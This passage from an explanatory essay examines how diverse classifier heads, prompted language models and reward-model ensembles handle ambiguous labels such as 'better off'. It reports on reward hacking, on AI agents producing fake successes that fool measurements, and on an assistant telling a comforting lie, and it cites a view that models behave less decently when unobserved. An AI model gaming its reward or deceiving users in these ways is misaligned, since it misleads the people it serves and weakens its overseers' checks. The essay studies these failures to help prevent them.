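| Content with very little | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.70 |
| Constant induced pleasure | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
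| Gloomy but accomplished | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.30 |

A user who takes "better off" to mean satisfaction gives that label to the top two lives. This rules out the objective-goods head but leaves the other two tied, because both label those lives the same way. Labelling the person with induced pleasure "not better off" breaks the tie. The user could have reached the same result with two labels, one for the deceived person and one for the person with induced pleasure, since each of the three heads labels that pair differently.

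The problem is worse in a large target set. If it contains 50 deceived people and they all rank highest, the user could use all 16 labels on them and still not separate pleasure from satisfaction. This problem didn't arise in the experiments with two heads, because any case on which two heads disagree helps to choose between them. With three or more, the program should look for cases on which the heads still tied for the lead disagree.

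Background knowledge can sometimes replace labels. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on detecting tampered measurements, where one head should learn whether an outcome is really good and the other whether the measurements make it look good. In their data, tampering never happened when the outcome was good, so the intended head was the one that output "no" whenever the two disagreed. Similarly, in the table of lives, satisfaction and desire disagree only about the deceived person, who counts as "not better off" on the desire reading. A user who knew this could tell the two heads apart without labels.

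### When no single head is correct

Disambiguation assumes that one head is correct or nearly correct. This is reasonable for Waterbirds, because the people who made the images knew which bird they had pasted onto which background. Labels of "better off" can't be checked against a similar record, and the people who supply them may have different theories of what the term means.

Suppose three people label the four odd lives, one reading "better off" as pleasure, one as satisfaction and one as objective goods. The majority label is "better off" for everyone except the person with induced pleasure. These labels match the satisfaction column exactly, so the satisfaction head scores 100%, but the other two labellers would each reject half of its answers. A head can therefore score perfectly on majority labels even when no two labellers share a reading.

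One person may also answer inconsistently. A woman might label 16 deceived people, ten as "not better off" and six as "better off". The objective-goods head matches ten of her labels and the other two heads match six, so the program keeps objective goods. She may be unsure about deception, or she may care whether a spouse or a distant colleague is responsible for it. The team could ask her to label the same vignettes again a few weeks later. She is probably unsure if many answers change, but if they stay the same, she may have a more precise reading that none of the heads has learned.

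The intended reading can also be missing from the heads. Suppose the user means desire, while the heads follow pleasure, satisfaction and objective goods. If she labels only the top two lives in the ranking, every head scores 50%. If she labels all four, satisfaction and objective goods tie at 75% and pleasure scores 25%. DivDis would still return a head, because it picks the one with the highest score, however low. As Benoit and colleagues point out, the second stage can't make up for a reading that the first stage missed.

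Daniels and colleagues also allow the intended classifier to combine several heads, for example by counting a person as better off only if the pleasure and satisfaction heads both label them better off. But no combination of the three heads can reproduce the desire labels in the table. Each head gives the deceived person and the person content with very little the same label, while desire gives them different labels. So if a consistent labeller contradicts the best head on cases she finds clear, that is good evidence that the team needs another head, not just more labels.

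### Selecting one head or keeping the whole set

The case for selecting one head is strongest when a program has to give a single answer. A selected head is also easier to criticise, because anyone can examine its answers. Keeping several heads doesn't avoid the choice if the program averages them. With confident heads for pleasure, satisfaction and objective goods, the average gives the satisfaction answers on all four odd lives, so the user has chosen satisfaction without meaning to. Adding two slightly different versions of the pleasure head would change the result to pleasure without any new argument for it.

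The set of heads is more useful as a record of ambiguity. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) mentions both uses of a diverse group of models, as candidates for selection and as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Daniels and colleagues also suggest that users could keep all the heads to estimate uncertainty better. In the target set of 100 lives, the three heads agree on the 80 ordinary ones. A program could label those automatically and refer the other 20 to a person, along with each head's answer. If the user later changed her mind about what "better off" means, she could switch heads without retraining.

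Artefacts and missed readings both make this record less reliable. Adding the length head would reduce the lives on which the heads are unanimous from 80 to about 40, and the program would send the other 40 ordinary people to a reviewer because of the length of their descriptions. Agreement can also mislead when the heads miss a reading. The three heads would agree that the woman addicted to joyless pills isn't better off, but she is under a theory that counts every strong desire.

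Whether to preserve disagreement also depends on where it comes from. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) compares training that preserves disagreement among models with training that suppresses it, using labels on which annotators differ. The better method depended on the structure of the annotators' disagreement. For welfare labels, a sensible policy would be to treat scattered slips as noise but keep a separate head for each stable group of labellers. If labellers are consistently split in half over whether the deceived man is better off, more votes won't show which half is right.

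## Language models as a source of rival readings

DivDis and D-BAT appeared several months before chatbots became popular. A language model will now list pleasure, life satisfaction, desire fulfilment and objective goods within seconds when asked what "better off" might mean, probably with a few theories that the table of lives leaves out. It can also write vignettes on which the theories differ. This weakens the circularity objection, because users no longer need to know the rival readings to get cases that separate them.

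*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), an essay on whether AI systems can be given the right goals, argues that we can now convey to a computer what our words mean and what we prefer, which nobody could do ten years ago. If so, there may be little reason to train classifiers to disagree in order to work out what a label means. But a model that can name a reading may still apply it badly to new cases, or apply it well but act on a different reading.

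### From a theory's name to a classifier

A theory's name identifies a single reading only if it settles how to label every case. "Desire fulfilment" doesn't, because versions of the theory disagree about how to label the case of the woman addicted to pills that give her no pleasure. A list with one entry for desire theories therefore combines at least two readings, and somebody has to notice this and write a definition for each.

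The language model can serve as a classifier when given a full definition. A team supplies the definition with each of the 1,000 vignettes, one at a time, and records the answers. The team can then test the answers with planted labels and edited texts, as it would test a head.

A prompted classifier, unlike a head, isn't trained on the original labels, so it must also be checked against them. If people labelled 100 source lives "better off" and the classifier with the objective-goods prompt rejects 30 of them, then either the labellers didn't mean objective goods or the prompt describes that reading badly.

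Famous cases will probably make these classifiers look better than they are. Philosophers have written about the experience machine and the deceived man for decades, and a language model was very likely trained on the standard verdicts. Armstrong (2026) raises the same worry about image benchmarks in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*. He reports that ACE separated tanks from darkness in a collection where the tanks appeared only on cloudy days. He adds that a well-trained image model could probably do this too, but only because its training data included so many tanks and forests that the test was no longer unfamiliar. For welfare, the scientist whose celebrated discovery turns out to be false after her death would make a better test than another experience machine, and an unpublished case would be better still.

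### "The measurements look good" and "the outcome is good"

The language-model experiment by Daniels and colleagues shows why it is hard to build a detector that can tell a good outcome from measurements that merely make the outcome look good in new cases, even though the difference is easy to state.

The experiment uses a benchmark in which several measurements record the results of an AI agent's behaviour. On the trusted examples the measurements are always accurate, so "the measurements look good" and "the outcome is good" are completely correlated. On a harder, untrusted set, the measurements sometimes look good when the outcome is bad. Daniels and colleagues used the trusted examples as source data and the untrusted ones as target data, ignoring the measurements for the target examples. About 10% of the target examples were fake successes, which suits ACE 0.1.

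ACE and DivDis were trained on two datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, using language models with 350 million and one billion parameters. The score was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

An existing method designed for this task scored highest on both datasets, with 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 1% of it on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE finished behind that method but well ahead of the other baselines. DivDis also beat those baselines on both datasets, though it trailed ACE, especially on Generated Stories. Scores are averages over eight runs.

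ACE did this with less information, because it didn't use the separate measurements on each example. However, it had an advantage because Daniels and colleagues knew which way the disagreements would go. They also warn against comparing their numbers with those in the original benchmark, where the winning method scored only 0.95 and 0.86. And because the untrusted examples are harder throughout, heads could disagree about difficult cases on which the two readings agree.

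The deceived man's case has much the same structure. His judgement of his life is a kind of measurement of his friendships, and it is wrong. ACE's result is therefore mildly encouraging for separating satisfaction from desire, provided the text contains evidence of the deception. But Daniels and colleagues didn't compare ACE with asking a large, current language model whether each outcome was good, so we can't conclude from the experiment that disagreement training beats a well-written prompt.

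### Which features of a new case matter

Armstrong makes his argument about language models in a 2026 series of posts on the internet forum LessWrong. The series is about "value generalisation", the ability to extend human values correctly to situations nobody has met before. Its theoretical part, *Value generalisation theory of change*, starts from the problem of model splintering. A goal such as "increase human happiness" refers to features in an agent's model of the world, so it may no longer be well defined if that model changes.

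Armstrong divides value generalisation into three steps: recognising that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that affects values, working out which features should guide the decision, and making a good decision. He grants that language models are good at discussing the decision, because they can use a large philosophical literature to compare what different values recommend. But he objects that they take the features from whatever description they receive. A loving relationship can sound like slavery if the writer leaves out the central facts and dwells on secondary ones.

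Armstrong illustrated this with an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's disguised version, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition. Armstrong asked Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, who was right.

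Claude sided with the objector. It recognised the resemblance to the story about Diogenes and said the first listener should have looked for a plucked bird, meaning a counterexample. It didn't consider that the listener might already have one.

Armstrong admits that the prompt was misleading, since "fellow" often means a person, but he regards that as the point, because people will sometimes describe cases badly to an AI system, by accident or on purpose. But the example is one prompt to one model, and he reports no comparison with human readers, many of whom might also have pictured a person.

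A vignette could mislead a language model in a similar way without any trick wording. It might devote three paragraphs to a man's cheerful dinners and half a sentence to what his friends say after he goes home. That half-sentence decides the label on the desire reading. A model that can state the desire theory perfectly but gives most weight to the dinners will return the same label as the pleasure reading.

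One commenter thought the chicken test reflected a difference in input rather than skill. The people watching Diogenes could see that he was holding a chicken, while a language model gets only a few words, such as "a featherless biped", which the commenter estimated to carry about 83 bits of information. The same limit prevents any head from finding a deception that a diary doesn't mention. Armstrong replied that a system trained to describe scenes might solve this example but would fail on some other unfamiliar scene, and he cited self-driving cars as evidence. He conceded that people who see skills steadily improving and people who see a new failure after every patch can both take the record as confirmation.

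Another commenter agreed that language models generalise less well than people, but thought many critics exaggerate the gap. A third argued that the models learn their values from human writing, so those values should extend about as far as ours and become uncertain where we would. If that is right, a language model's list of readings would be roughly as complete as a well-read person's and have the same blind spots.

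### Knowing a reading and acting on it

A model could label every vignette correctly on the desire reading and still tell the deceived man that his friends adore him, because its training rewarded replies that people enjoyed. Armstrong draws this distinction between an AI knowing what humans would consider best and doing it. He concludes that developers should build an explicit method of generalising values into an AI's goals, instead of hoping that its knowledge will guide its behaviour. He is seeking funding to develop such a method, possibly through a company, and says the case for treating this as a single problem rests on a judgement call.

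The third commenter was more optimistic about current models. They thought that models inherit from human writing a concern for being seen as decent, which usually leads to decent behaviour but is less reliable when nobody is checking. They also thought that later training could spoil that concern.

Disagreement training produces classifiers, and someone has to connect one of them to an AI's behaviour before the AI will act on that classifier's reading. Developers of language models commonly make this connection with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. They use its scores to train the language model or to choose among the language model's responses.

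Preference labels can be as ambiguous as "better off". A rater may choose a reply because it is pleasant or because it would help the user achieve something, and in most pairs the same reply may do both. A reward model that learns to reward only pleasantness will pass its tests on such pairs. A language model trained against it can then earn high scores with pleasant but useless replies, a failure known as *reward hacking* or overoptimization.

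### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by training five reward models instead of one. All five started from the same pretrained network and used the same data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement.

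They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. If $R_i$ is the score from member $i$, $\bar R$ is the average and $k$ is the number of members, the penalised score is

$$R=\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

In this example, the deceived man asks an assistant about his friends, and the assistant has seen their messages. All the scores are invented. Every member gives an honest reply 0.70. Members that score by pleasure give a comforting lie 0.90, and a member that scores by desire gives it 0.10. The table shows the lie's combined score with $\lambda=0.5$.

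| Members | Average | Average minus penalty | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five follow pleasure | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Four follow pleasure, one follows desire | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

When one member dissents, the lie still has a higher average score than the honest reply, but it scores lower on the two cautious measures. The cautious measures don't change the result when five members share a reading, because there is no disagreement to penalise.

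Coste and colleagues found that neither of the two cautious scores led to overoptimization when used to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, even after they had mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs. The plain average did lead to overoptimization with those labels. When they instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization, and combining them with a small penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

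Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each network. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged on new outputs, more so if they came from different pretraining runs. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time on two of the tasks.

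This variety improved the selection of summaries for Reddit posts, as measured by a larger reward model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model scored higher than the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of reward models with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

The remaining failures are more relevant to rival readings. After training with a separately pretrained ensemble, about half of a dialogue assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, although raters had shown only a slight preference for longer ones. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements. They had learned something like the length head,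 and their agreement made the artefact look trustworthy.

Reward models that share pretraining tend to share a reading because they start with the same features, and the bias towards easy features leads them to rely on the same ones. A new seed for the final layer does little to change that. Separate pretraining changes the features somewhat, but Eisenstein and colleagues drew all their pretraining text from the same source and used one type of network. They suggest that reinforcement learning can push responses so far from the preference data that every model extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

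Adding members doesn't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains carry over to the true reward when the learned reward is close enough to it, and uses this to explain why averaging reward models helps. How much averaging helps depends on how far the members' errors are independent. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ members has error variance

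$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, five members reduce the variance by only 16%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 20%.

Using models from different developers is an obvious way to lower the correlation between their errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the errors will differ enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with evaluators from four families of language models, one of which was the model in training. The reward was the evaluators' average confidence that a solution was right. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

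Researchers have also looked for ensembles that need less compute or have more varied members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three heads on one shared network performed about as well as three separate reward models. According to the survey in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles resist reward hacking better when each member has its own small set of trainable additions to the network than when it has only its own final layer, and other researchers have stressed diversity in the reward signals themselves. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that the best weight for each member depends on its quality and its correlation with the others, but leaves how to cultivate diversity to future work.

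A disagreement loss on unlabelled pairs of responses would be a natural way to make the members of a reward ensemble disagree. But a reward ensemble is meant to avoid bad responses, not to find out what people meant. If its members were the four readings of "better off", taking the lowest score would count a life as better off only if it was better off on all four readings. None of the four odd lives would qualify. This rule may be a sensible precaution, but it is also a demanding theory of well-being that the team might not have meant to adopt.

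### The two routes on the same lives

The table compares the results a team could expect from asking a language model for readings and from training heads on the team's own labels. These are predictions from the evidence so far, since none of the studies described here directly compares the two methods on welfare labels.

| Case | Asking a language model | Disagreement training |
|---|---|---|
| Contented but deceived | Names the distinction at once, but may overlook a brief mention of the deception | Needs enough deceived people in the target data, and may settle on a commoner disagreement |
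| Constant induced pleasure | Knows the standard examples, which makes its answers weak evidence about new ones | Needs such lives in the target data, though other lives can also separate pleasure from satisfaction |
| Gloomy but accomplished | Lists the readings, but may follow the gloomy tone of the text | Has many real examples to learn from, but a head may learn tone |
| Content with very little | Gives a label that depends on which goods the prompt lists | Must find a rare disagreement between desire and objective goods |
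| Good lives with longer descriptions | Misses the problem unless someone asks it to inspect the dataset | Is likely to produce a length head |
| A reading that nobody has put into words | Probably leaves it out | Could find it if the network learns it easily |

A language model is better at finding readings already discussed in the literature. It can list the desire reading, for example, even if the dataset contains no examples of deceived people that would reveal it. Disagreement training is more useful for exposing quirks in the labels, because a classifier trained on them might learn a rule such as "described in more than 150 words", which a philosopher would never include in a list of readings.

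A team could use each method to check the other. The language model would supply definitions and draft vignettes for the target set, and the team would train heads on the original labels. If a head matched the prompted desire classifier on disputed lives, the team could plausibly call it a desire reading. If a head matched none of the prompts, the team would need to read its cases to see whether it was an artefact or an unlisted reading. If a prompt fitted the source labels but matched no head, that would suggest training had missed a reading.

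This check is weaker if the heads use the same language model that answers the prompts, because both would rely on the same pretrained features. Both might then base their answers on the cheerful dinners instead of the half-sentence about the friends. If that model also wrote the vignettes, it might describe every deceived person in the same knowing tone, which would add another cue. People should therefore write some of the test cases and label them without seeing either set of answers.
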